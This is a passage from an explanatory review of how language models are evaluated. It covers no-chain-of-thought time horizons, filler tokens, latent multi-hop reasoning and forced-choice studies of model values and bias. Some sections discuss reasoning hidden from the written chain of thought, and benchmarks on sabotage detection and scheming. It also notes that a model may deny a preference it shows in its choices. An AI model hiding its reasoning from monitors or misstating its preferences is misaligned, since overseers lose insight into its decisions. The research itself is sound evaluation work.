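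### Time horizons without a chain of thought

*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, measures this ability across 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and puzzles. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, summarize the results for 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. Their main measure is the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for questions that a model answers correctly half the time. They estimate it by fitting the curve

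$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+(t/t_{50})^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the human solving time, $t_{50}$ is the horizon, and $k$ determines how quickly success falls on longer questions. If $k$ were 1 and the horizon 3 minutes, the model would answer 80% of 45-second questions and 20% of 12-minute ones.

The human times are for someone with a calculator, pen and paper. Some come from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. As a check, the researchers also measured difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve each question.

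Ward and colleagues used structured-output constraints and prompts tailored to each benchmark to block written reasoning before the answer. These methods also make reasoning models respond in an unfamiliar way, so the researchers describe their results as a lower bound. Some benchmarks require longer answers, such as programs, and generating the tokens in those answers gives the model additional forward passes.

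GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. The 3-minute figure is very uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a follow-up with the same tasks, gives it a 95% interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the paper's co-authors, had estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics. Because he used only mathematics, the two estimates do not show which model is better.

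Across all models since 2019, the horizon doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691. In work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Kwa and colleagues had found a shorter doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends separate after GPT-4 because most later progress came from written reasoning. This is plausible, but 182 days lies within the interval for the slower trend, and the tasks differ. Without written reasoning, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days depending on the subject, so a trend based only on mathematics may not match the overall one.

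#### A newer model outgrows the test

The follow-up tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The benchmarks included too few long tasks to show where Astra begins to fail. The curve fitted to the short-answer tasks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper bound.

The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Removing the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved gave 9 minutes instead. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

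One commenter objected that the assumed zeros largely determine the result, and that Astra might solve about half of new tasks lasting two to four hours. He would conclude only that the horizon, if it can be defined, is probably above 8 minutes. The objection is reasonable, because no measured result supports the zeros. The 80% horizon depends less on them, rising from about 1 minute without the imaginary tasks to 1.5 minutes with them.

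Accuracy on individual benchmarks is easier to interpret than a combined horizon. The table shows some of the results without written reasoning:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra improved greatly on some tasks and only slightly on others. Its horizons on individual tasks ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on a test of detecting sabotage. In puzzles such as KenKen, each entry restricts the others, so a solver usually has to try several possibilities in turn. The time a person needs to answer a question therefore doesn't capture everything that makes it hard to answer immediately.

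### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Researchers place meaningless text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer to separate the effect of extra computation from that of written intermediate results. This filler lets the model do more computation in parallel, but it does not add sequential steps or provide written results to build on. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with enough filler tokens can compute every function in TC⁰, but filler cannot extend it beyond that class.

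Early experiments suggested that ordinary models could not make use of filler tokens. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced the chain of thought with dots and found no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that a small model could benefit from them after special training. Its task was to find three numbers in a list that add up to a given total, which suits filler because the model can check many combinations at the same time.

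Some recent models benefit without such training, but two studies from July 2026 disagree about how general the effect is. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models nested arithmetic and four-digit multiplication. The table compares immediate answers with answers after the numbers from 1 to 100:

| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with filler | Multiplication | Multiplication with filler |
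|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but that figure is less reliable because the researchers could not insert the filler into its response themselves.

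Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found much larger gains in closely related models. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2.5's from 31% to 46%. Differences in tasks and prompts may explain why Baherwani and colleagues saw no gain on arithmetic for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

The studies also disagree about whether the kind of filler matters. Brauer and colleagues got similar results with dots, numbers and letters, as long as the sequence was not scrambled. Baherwani and colleagues found that some kinds of filler helped Qwen3-235B only when the prompt contained worked examples, and hurt performance otherwise. Word lists reduced another model's multiplication score to nearly zero because it wrote long outputs instead of using the short answer format.

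Brauer and colleagues have the stronger evidence that filler can support real computation. In one of their questions, DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. They read the model's internal activations at each filler position and usually found the first number early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the activations still contained both numbers but not the sum.

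To test whether the model uses this information, they copied its internal state at the filler positions from one question to another. With 100 dots, the model then answered the second question with the first question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens. This shows that the filler positions influence the answer, although most copies did not switch it completely.

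That explanation does not account for every gain. In one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to the question, and the filler still helped. It must have worked in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention. Astra's results were mixed too. In the follow-up to *Think Fast*, 500 filler tokens raised its score in competition mathematics by 12 points, but 10 tokens lowered its score on a numerical test about scheming by 14 points.

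Repeating the question works differently from adding filler. A transformer reads from left to right, so it processes the beginning of a prompt without information from the end. When the prompt is repeated, the model can use the whole first copy while processing the second. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports improvements in 47 of 70 tests and no losses. An earlier study, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), found no effect on three question-answering datasets. That study repeated only the question within the prompt and tested older models, so the results may not conflict. An evaluator who reports a no-CoT score should state whether the prompt contained repetitions or filler.

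### Joining facts in one pass

Questions that connect several facts make it easier to count the steps needed to answer. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model has to identify Stevie Wonder, then recall his mother. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) found strong evidence that models perform the first step internally, but only moderate evidence for the second.

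A model may also answer such a question correctly because a training text links the first and last facts directly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules this out by using invented facts. After training a model on the statement that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, the researchers asked it who created Kevin's favorite language. The model often answered correctly without a chain of thought. It could not have memorized a link between Kevin and Python's creator, so it must have joined the two facts internally.

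Questions that need more steps remain difficult. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps, although they knew every individual fact. When the prompt contained the facts under invented names, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps. At six steps, Kimi scored 29% and the other two did no better than chance.

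The order of a model's layers helps explain the difficulty. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier work showing that models often find the connecting entity but fail to use it in later layers. Brauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which copying activations from late layers into earlier ones corrected up to 66% of previously wrong answers. The model may therefore find the first fact only after it has passed the layers that could retrieve the second.

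Filler tokens can also help with these questions. According to Brauer and colleagues, Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

GPT-6 Astra seems to manage longer chains than earlier models. In an informal test of 24 prompts, Subramani compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One prompt required the model to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Other versions added steps by describing Belgrade indirectly:

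| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, who was born in Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five steps and Sol's at two or three. Each percentage rests on only 20 or 50 attempts, and Astra may have skipped some steps. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens in any attempt, but outsiders can't check that count. Subramani also notes that the questions Astra missed would take a person who knew the facts less than two minutes, well below the time horizon that the follow-up estimated for Astra.

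Astra's architecture may contribute to the difference. Subramani describes it as a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once per token, although Raschka treats some claims about its design as rumors. Looping could give the model another chance to retrieve a fact from early layers. Subramani reports that OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence. A fixed number of loops would still leave Astra within TC⁰, but *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a model whose depth grows even slightly with the input can probably go beyond it.

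### The value of a one-token answer as evidence

A one-token answer can result from real computation, but how much it shows about a model's reasoning depends on how much reasoning the question needs and how much the model can do in one pass. In Subramani's test, a one-word answer from Sol is decent evidence of what it can work out when the question has two steps. When the question has five, the answer is little better than a guess, but an evaluator who sees only the word cannot tell the difference.

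An evaluator can find where a model's answers without written reasoning stop being reliable by adding steps to a problem one at a time, as Subramani did, and comparing the results with answers given after written reasoning. The limit has to be measured separately for each model and type of task, since Astra can solve most competition problems without written reasoning but few KenKen puzzles. Answers to questions with no correct answer, such as moral dilemmas, can't be scored for accuracy, so the evaluator has to check whether the model's verdict changes when it can reason in writing first.

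## Experiments that add or remove permitted answers

When a question has no correct answer, an evaluator can add or remove an option to test whether the list of options shaped a model's choice. If the model drops its earlier choice when "no preference" is added, that choice depended at least partly on the list. Researchers have run this test with questions about human lives, moral values, stereotypes and conflicting sources, and their results seem to disagree. Much of the debate over these results concerns the claim that language models have values of their own.

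### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". The prompt offered no way to express indifference or decline, so it forced a choice even without a token mask.

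Models sometimes favour a letter regardless of what it stands for. To cancel this out, the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, usually ten times per order, and combined the answers. A model that prefers the parrot should pick A when the parrot comes first and B when it comes second. A model that always answers A selects each outcome 50% of the time in the combined results.

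The researchers then estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that expresses how much the model values it. They treated this utility as a random quantity with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, which gives the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ as

$$P_{xy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right),\qquad d=\mu_x-\mu_y,\qquad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the two means, $s$ measures the combined randomness, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If both variances are 1 and the means differ by 1, the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean about 76% of the time. A single set of utilities has to fit all the choices, so a good fit is evidence that the choices are orderly.

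The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Probes could predict the utilities from the models' activations. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data.

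The probes add limited support because the researchers trained them on the forced choices. They show that a model's activations contain information that predicts those choices, but not that the model would express the same preferences if it could decline. The open-ended questions are a better test, although asking which single painting to save also assumes the model will choose one. GPT-4o's rankings stayed similar across seven languages, several wordings and different option labels, but none of these variations added a neutral answer.

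#### What an exchange rate means

The paper's most striking result concerns human lives. For each country $X$, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ lives:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

Setting the utility curves for two countries equal gives an exchange rate between lives in those countries. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny this preference when asked directly.

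A large exchange rate does not necessarily reflect a strong preference. If two countries have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate is

$$r=e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$$

A rate of ten therefore requires a utility gap of $2.3a$. If the slope is 0.1 and each outcome's utility has a variance of 1, the gap is 0.23, and the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 56% of the time. With a slope of 1 and the same exchange rate, it would choose the Japanese life 95% of the time. A rate of ten can come from a strong preference between nationalities or from a slight one in a model whose choices hardly depend on the number of lives. An evaluator needs the choice probabilities as well as the rate to tell these apart.

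#### Repeated letters as a sign of indifference

Mazeika and colleagues anticipate the objection that a model has no real preference if it picks the same letter in both orders of the options. They argue that models do this to express indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered A in both orders when choosing between a car and \$3,000, but consistently chose the money when offered \$10,000 and the car when offered \$1,000. Counting a repeated letter as a 50% preference for each option also made the utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fit.

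This explanation is convincing for the car, because the indifference falls between two clear preferences. In other cases, a 50% result might mean that the model needs more information, or would refuse to compare the two outcomes if it could, rather than that it values them equally. The explanation also does not cover cases in which a model leans the same way in both orders but would have chosen a neutral answer if one were permitted.

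### Country rankings with and without a midpoint

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives for every pair of the 11 countries from the exchange-rate experiment, in both directions. In one version, the model answered on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The other version used a four-point scale without a midpoint, so every answer favoured one country. They repeated each comparison three times and averaged the ratings for each country on a scale from 0 to 1.

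When the midpoint was available, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. A ranking of countries appeared only on the four-point scale. Khan and colleagues conclude that such rankings largely result from how the evaluator asks the question, and that it is a mistake to call them deeply ingrained biases.

The experiment is strong evidence that GPT-4o does not rank lives when it isn't forced to. It is weaker evidence that the forced ranking is meaningless, because a model can slightly favour one country and still select "No preference" as the best answer. The experiment also covers only one model and averages ratings instead of computing exchange rates, so it does not directly test the ten-to-one figure.

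A midpoint made much less difference in another of the paper's experiments. Five models compared cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, on scales with four, five and six points. Only the five-point scale has a midpoint. For each cultural dimension, the average ratings on the three scales had a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.09, on a range from 0 to 1. Omitting a neutral answer therefore does not always change results as much as it changed the ranking of countries.

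### Neutral answers about moral values

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values should generally take priority when the two conflict. The pairs were drawn from 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. One version of the question permitted only the two values as answers, while another also offered the neutral answers "equal" and "it depends".

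The models chose one of these neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of the expanded questions, so even the most decisive model declined to rank the values almost half the time. A forced ranking therefore consists largely of preferences that the models would not otherwise have stated. The models may still have values, because "it depends" is a sensible reply to an abstract question about truthfulness and privacy.

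Mahajan and colleagues then checked whether the stated rankings matched the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The result depended heavily on where they allowed neutral answers:

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
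|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The increase in the second row supports part of the argument in *Utility Engineering*. When models could decline to rank two values, the preferences they still stated better predicted their choices in concrete situations. Forcing models to answer every question had added weak or arbitrary preferences that obscured this relationship.

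The low correlations in the last row are harder to interpret. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so a model that chose them in 95% of the dilemmas would have only 150 decisions left for ranking 16 values. A correlation near zero may reflect too little data rather than a conflict between what the model states and what it does. The researchers consider the measure unreliable under these conditions and recommend including neutral answers in the analysis.

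### Preferences over weaker and stronger versions

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) kept the forced choice but changed the test of coherence. They argue that fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test, because real values should also apply to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved A to B.

The researchers took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a ladder of seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable. A ladder about protecting a threatened species might run from weak protection to very strong protection. People revised some of the versions, and GPT-5.5 checked that each step was a real improvement. This left 100 ladders. Each tested model compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, with each order used in half the trials. The researchers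 then checked whether the model ever chose a better version in a smaller share of trials than a worse one.

Across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, an average of only 59.5% of the resulting curves never fell. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. They could evidently rank the versions but did not apply that ranking consistently when comparing a version with something else. Reasoning raised the share of curves that never fell by 17 to 33 percentage points in three GPT-5.4 models but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% in GLM-4.5-Hybrid.

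A single small dip makes the whole curve fail this test. Less strict measures showed a clear pattern. The closest curve without dips fitted the data well, and a version's position on the ladder helped predict choices the researchers had held back. The models therefore responded to the improvements, even though their preferences did not follow the exact order.

The test is also lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that always answered A would choose every version in exactly 10 of 20 trials and get a perfect score without having any preference. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its curves were notably flat, and it had the smallest share of statistically significant upward trends, at 58.0%. Its score may be high partly because the improvements hardly affected its choices.

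Ajayi and colleagues offered no neutral option, so they could not check whether models would have declined the comparisons that produced the dips. They report that the models usually chose decisively, with win rates near 0 or 1. But at a temperature of zero, a model that leans 51% to 49% towards one statement in both orders chooses it every time, so consistent answers do not show that a preference is strong.

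### Leanings that survive a neutral option

Two other studies found that models' leanings often persist when a neutral answer is available. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested social bias by making models choose between two people or two sentences without enough information to decide. In BBQ, the model reads a short scene and says which of two people did something that fits a stereotype. In DiscrimEvalGen, it chooses who should receive a benefit, and in DecodingTrust-Toxicity, it chooses who is more likely to have written a toxic sentence. In StereoSet and RedditBias, it chooses which of two sentences describes a more unusual situation.

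The researchers ran each question 25 times in each order and let the models write out their reasoning before answering. They measured bias as the difference between the two sides' shares of the answers, so 0 means balance and 100 means the model always favours the same side. They then added a third option, "Prefer not to answer". The table averages the results for gender over ten models.

| Test | Neutral option chosen | Bias without it | Bias with it | Models that moved by 5 points or more |
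|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 6% | 59 | 60 | 1 of 10 |
| RedditBias | 20% | 72 | 76 | 4 of 10 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | 29% | 89 | 94 | 3 of 10 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | 87% | 26 | 19 | 6 of 10 |
| BBQ | 95% | 23 | 12 | 9 of 10 |

Across the five tests, the neutral option changed the measured bias by at least 5 points in 23 of the 50 results for gender. It made the most difference in the tests where models chose it most. On DiscrimEvalGen, the bias of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 77 to 33. Marcuzzi and colleagues write that the option rarely changes the measured bias by more than 5 points, which is true of StereoSet, where the models seldom chose it, but not of the gender results overall.

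The researchers leave out neutral answers when they calculate bias, which also affects these numbers. If a model declines 24 times and gives one stereotypical answer, that question counts as fully biased, just as if all 25 answers had been stereotypical. The number of biased answers can therefore fall sharply while the score stays the same. If a model declines all 25 times, the question counts as balanced. Some of the decrease on BBQ may come from counting such questions as balanced, and not from fairer choices among the few non-neutral answers that remain.

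The study has better evidence that forced choices are not just noise. Some models leaned consistently toward certain answers even when they wrote that they were choosing at random. Random choices would have matched about half the time after the order of the answers changed, but on StereoSet the models picked the same sentence 59% to 82% of the time. The researchers found these replies by searching for keywords, a rough method, so they also instructed the models to answer randomly. Llama-3.1-70B still had a bias of 72 on DiscrimEvalGen, while GPT-OSS-120B came much closer to random choice, at 11.

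In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied which sources models favour. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on a fact about an invented person, place or organisation, such as a date of birth. One table might come from a government agency and the other from a social media user. The researchers measured how much the sources changed the probabilities of the two answers, without having the models write out any reasoning. Most models favoured governments most, then newspapers, and individuals least.

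When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", 11 of the 13 models kept the same ranking of sources. This was a weak test for nine of the models, which gave the new option an average probability of about 12% or less when the tables named their sources, so it took little away from the other answers. The other four gave it between 40% and 56%. Only two models changed their ranking, so at least two of these four kept theirs despite a strong tendency to abstain. The preference for official sources therefore does not depend on forcing the models to choose.

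### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Khan and colleagues' experiment and the neutrality rates in *Mind the Gap* concern how often a model commits to an answer, whereas the studies of bias and sources mainly measure which way it leans when it does. A model can decline nearly always and still lean consistently in the remaining cases, as in the earlier example of a model that answers "It depends" 90% of the time.

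The topic also affects how often models use a neutral option. The bias study and the source study both tested Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, and in both studies the correct response was arguably to abstain, since the prompts did not contain enough information to decide. On BBQ's questions about gender, Llama chose the neutral option 93% of the time and Qwen nearly 100%. When sources conflicted, they gave it average probabilities of only 42% and 46%. Missing information alone cannot explain this difference. The models may have learned to be careful when a question involves stereotypes, which fits Marcuzzi and colleagues' suggestion that neutral answers can be a defensive habit. The comparison is imperfect because the models reasoned in writing only in the bias study and the two studies worded the options differently.

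Those wordings have different meanings. "No preference" and "equal" express a judgment that two options have the same value, while "it depends" means that more context is needed. "Prefer not to answer" is a refusal, and "can't be answered" is a claim about the available information. None of these studies compared all of these wordings on the same questions, so it is unclear how much the wording contributed to the differences between their results. Evaluators should record each type of neutral answer separately.

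*Utility Engineering* therefore offers stronger evidence that models make orderly choices than that they hold particular values. A model's forced choices contain real patterns, some of which predict its decisions elsewhere. But GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country disappeared when the model was allowed to answer that it had no preference. The ranking is therefore not a belief in the sense used here, because a belief must be stable across ways of asking. The preference for government sources comes closer to meeting that standard, though Schuster and colleagues did not look for it in the models' internal activations.

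### Factual questions without a correct option

On factual questions, a missing option can make every permitted answer wrong. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether four models detect this. It used questions about ranked preferences because simple rules determine which ones have an answer. If someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, they must also prefer apples to cherries. But if we know only that they prefer both apples and bananas to cherries, we can't determine how they rank apples against bananas.

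Even when the models could answer freely, they did much worse on questions without a determinate answer than on matching questions with one, and in several settings their accuracy was close to zero. They usually made an assumption that let them answer, and seldom said that it was an assumption. For example, when comparing two bundles of items, they nearly always preferred the one containing the highest-ranked item, even if that was its only item and the other bundle had 20. A restricted list of answers is therefore not the only reason that models answer questions they should decline.

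Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped more than adding "if known" to an open question. On questions with incomplete rankings, the option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro identify missing information, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to select it even when the answer followed from the rankings.

Hosseini and colleagues also gave the models several proposed solutions and asked them to choose one that met a condition. One such condition was that a matching between two groups be stable, meaning that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Some questions contained no valid solution, so the correct answer was "none of the above". Including this option raised average accuracy, but the models seldom chose it even when every other option was wrong. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a model judged the solution it picked to be correct.

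These results suggest that a test should include both questions for which the extra option is right and questions for which it is wrong. A model that always abstains would get a perfect score if the extra option were always right, and a model that never abstains would go undetected if it were always wrong.

### Required fields and valid but wrong orders

A schema can create the same problem by requiring a value that does not exist. Suppose a program extracts due dates from invoices and its schema requires a date in every record. If an invoice has no due date, the mask blocks an empty value and any explanation, so the model has to write a date. It might copy the invoice's issue date. The record satisfies the schema and looks just like a correct one, and the program raises no error. The no-harm proof does not cover this kind of mask.

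The developer can fix the schema by allowing `null` for empty fields, but the model still has to use it correctly. When Hosseini and colleagues told models to return `null` if a problem had no solution, the models recognised more unsolvable problems but also rejected some solvable ones. A developer who makes a field optional should therefore count both how often the model invents a missing value and how often it omits one that the document contains.

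Software that places orders can fail in a similar way. Suppose a café's ordering assistant has to choose between `small` and `large`, and a customer asks for a medium coffee. Either choice produces a valid order for the wrong size. If a customer asks for a sandwich without onions and the schema has no field for removing ingredients, the order can be valid but will omit that request. The model may have understood both requests, so the orders are poor evidence of what it understood.

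An order can also be wrong when the schema permits the right one, for instance if the customer asks for a large coffee and the model writes `small`. This error isn't caused by a missing option, so adding options would not prevent it. To find out which problem occurred, a developer can compare the order with the customer's words and check whether the schema permitted the requested order. If it did not, the assistant needs a way to report that an item is unavailable or to ask the customer a question before placing the order.

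## Comparisons of short closed answers with open text and reasoned answers

A user who thinks a chatbot is evading a question may demand "yes or no, one word" and treat the reply as a confession. In one example from online forums, the question is "Do you love me?" The demand excludes any reply that explains what love could mean for a language model, so "Yes" may only be the likelier of two replies that the model would seldom give without the restriction. The user may instead conclude that the model's usual, more careful answers hide its real feelings. The example only illustrates the problem, because a single reply with nothing to compare it with is not evidence for either reading.

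The user could learn more by asking a few more questions. A model with a settled view should give the opposite word when asked "Would it be wrong to say that you love me?" and reach the same conclusion in a full paragraph. The single word also doesn't show whether the model reasoned first or answered in a single pass. Researchers have made similar comparisons with exam questions, political surveys and moral dilemmas.

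### First-token reading and the written answer

Some early comparisons kept the question fixed and changed only how researchers read the reply. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six open-weight chat models 414 survey questions about public issues, ten times each with the options in different orders. They compared the option read from the first token with the option the model chose in its full written reply, which a trained classifier identified with 99% accuracy. The two differed for 66.2% of Llama-2-7B's answers and 13.3% of Llama-2-70B's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the mismatch rate ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral-8x7B to 51.4% for Llama-2-7B.

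First-token reading fails when a reply begins with something other than an option letter, such as "Sure" or "It depends", which the model in the earlier example answers 90% of the time. In its written replies, Llama-2-7B refused to answer about half of the survey questions, but a first-token reading could still attribute an opinion to it on those questions.

The first token can also depend more on the rest of the prompt than on the question. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the answer read from Llama-2-70B's first token was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers varied far more.

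A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested whether first-token or written answers are more stable when the options are reordered. It measured the entropy of repeated answers, which is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and 2 bits if it spreads its answers evenly over four options. Gemma-7B's entropy was 0.87 for first-token answers and 0.56 for written answers, while Mistral-7B's was 0.52 for both. Mistral usually starts its answer with the option's letter, so its first-token and written answers differed on only 10.2% of questions, compared with 56.8% for Gemma. The choice between the two methods also changed Gemma's MMLU score from 30.2% to 50.8%.

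These rates describe small models from 2023 and 2024, and evaluators should not apply them to current ones. Evaluators can easily check the cause in any model by comparing the two readings on a sample of questions. The written replies still answer multiple-choice questions, so they show which option the model chose, not what it would have said without a list.

### Eight ways to produce a survey answer

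*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods using newer models. Each model was given a description of a real survey participant and asked to predict that person's answer. The questions covered votes in the 2016 American election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, as well as American attitudes to social change. Ten open-weight models, including two Qwen3 models tested with thinking mode both on and off, produced 32 million answers.

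Three of the methods read token probabilities. Three others generate JSON under a mask, containing a single option, a reasoning field followed by an option, or a probability for every option. In the remaining two methods, the model writes freely and then classifies its own text. The options appeared in four versions, as full text or letters, each in original or reversed order. For six of the methods, the table shows how well the answers agreed across these versions, measured by Fleiss' kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

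| Method | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First-token reading | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First-token reading under a mask | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One option in masked JSON | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning, then one option, in masked JSON | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Free text, then classification | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Masked JSON with a single option was almost as stable as free text, and both were much more stable than first-token reading. The closed format therefore can't have caused most of the instability. A reasoning field did not make the answers more stable.

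The masked single option was also the best or nearly the best predictor of how people had voted. Compared with first-token reading, it raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.15 for the American election and by 0.22 to 0.24 for the German ones. Free text raised it slightly less and took far more computation. On the attitude questions, the single option did not improve the score significantly, and the reasoning field improved it most, by 0.05. Some of these gains reflect formatting, because the researchers counted invalid answers as wrong and the probability methods produced more of them. Thinking mode did not consistently bring group-level answers closer to the survey results.

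All these accuracy scores measure how well a model imitates other people. Ahnert and colleagues note that they aim to simulate survey participants, not to evaluate the model itself. A method that predicts a Texan conservative's vote well may be a poor way to find out how the model answers when it isn't imitating someone. The stability scores are more relevant to this because they don't require human answers for comparison, although a model that relies on a simple stereotype would also give stable answers.

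Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Too Open for Opinion?* that such simulations should use more open text, because fixed options hide views that researchers did not anticipate. They found that only 11 of 53 simulation studies included any. The paper does not test this argument with an experiment, and the survey comparison suggests that free text has little advantage when the options are known and complete, as they are for a vote.

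### Values in short decisions and long arguments

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that models express in short and long answers. They tested five model families with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For the short answers, each model read 1,360 everyday dilemmas and chose one of two actions for each. One dilemma asks whether Emma should publicly disclose her health status. Choosing to disclose it counts as favouring values such as honesty and courage, while choosing to keep it private counts as favouring independence and privacy. An algorithm designed to rank players in team games then used all these choices to estimate how strongly the model favoured each of 301 values.

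For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with the values they preferred most. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier counted as more preferred.

Rankings from short answers correlated only weakly with rankings from long answers at every length. Assistant training modestly improved the agreement. The long-answer rankings also varied with the number of arguments, and those based on 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than to those based on 5. Asking for a long answer therefore does not in itself reveal one fixed set of priorities.

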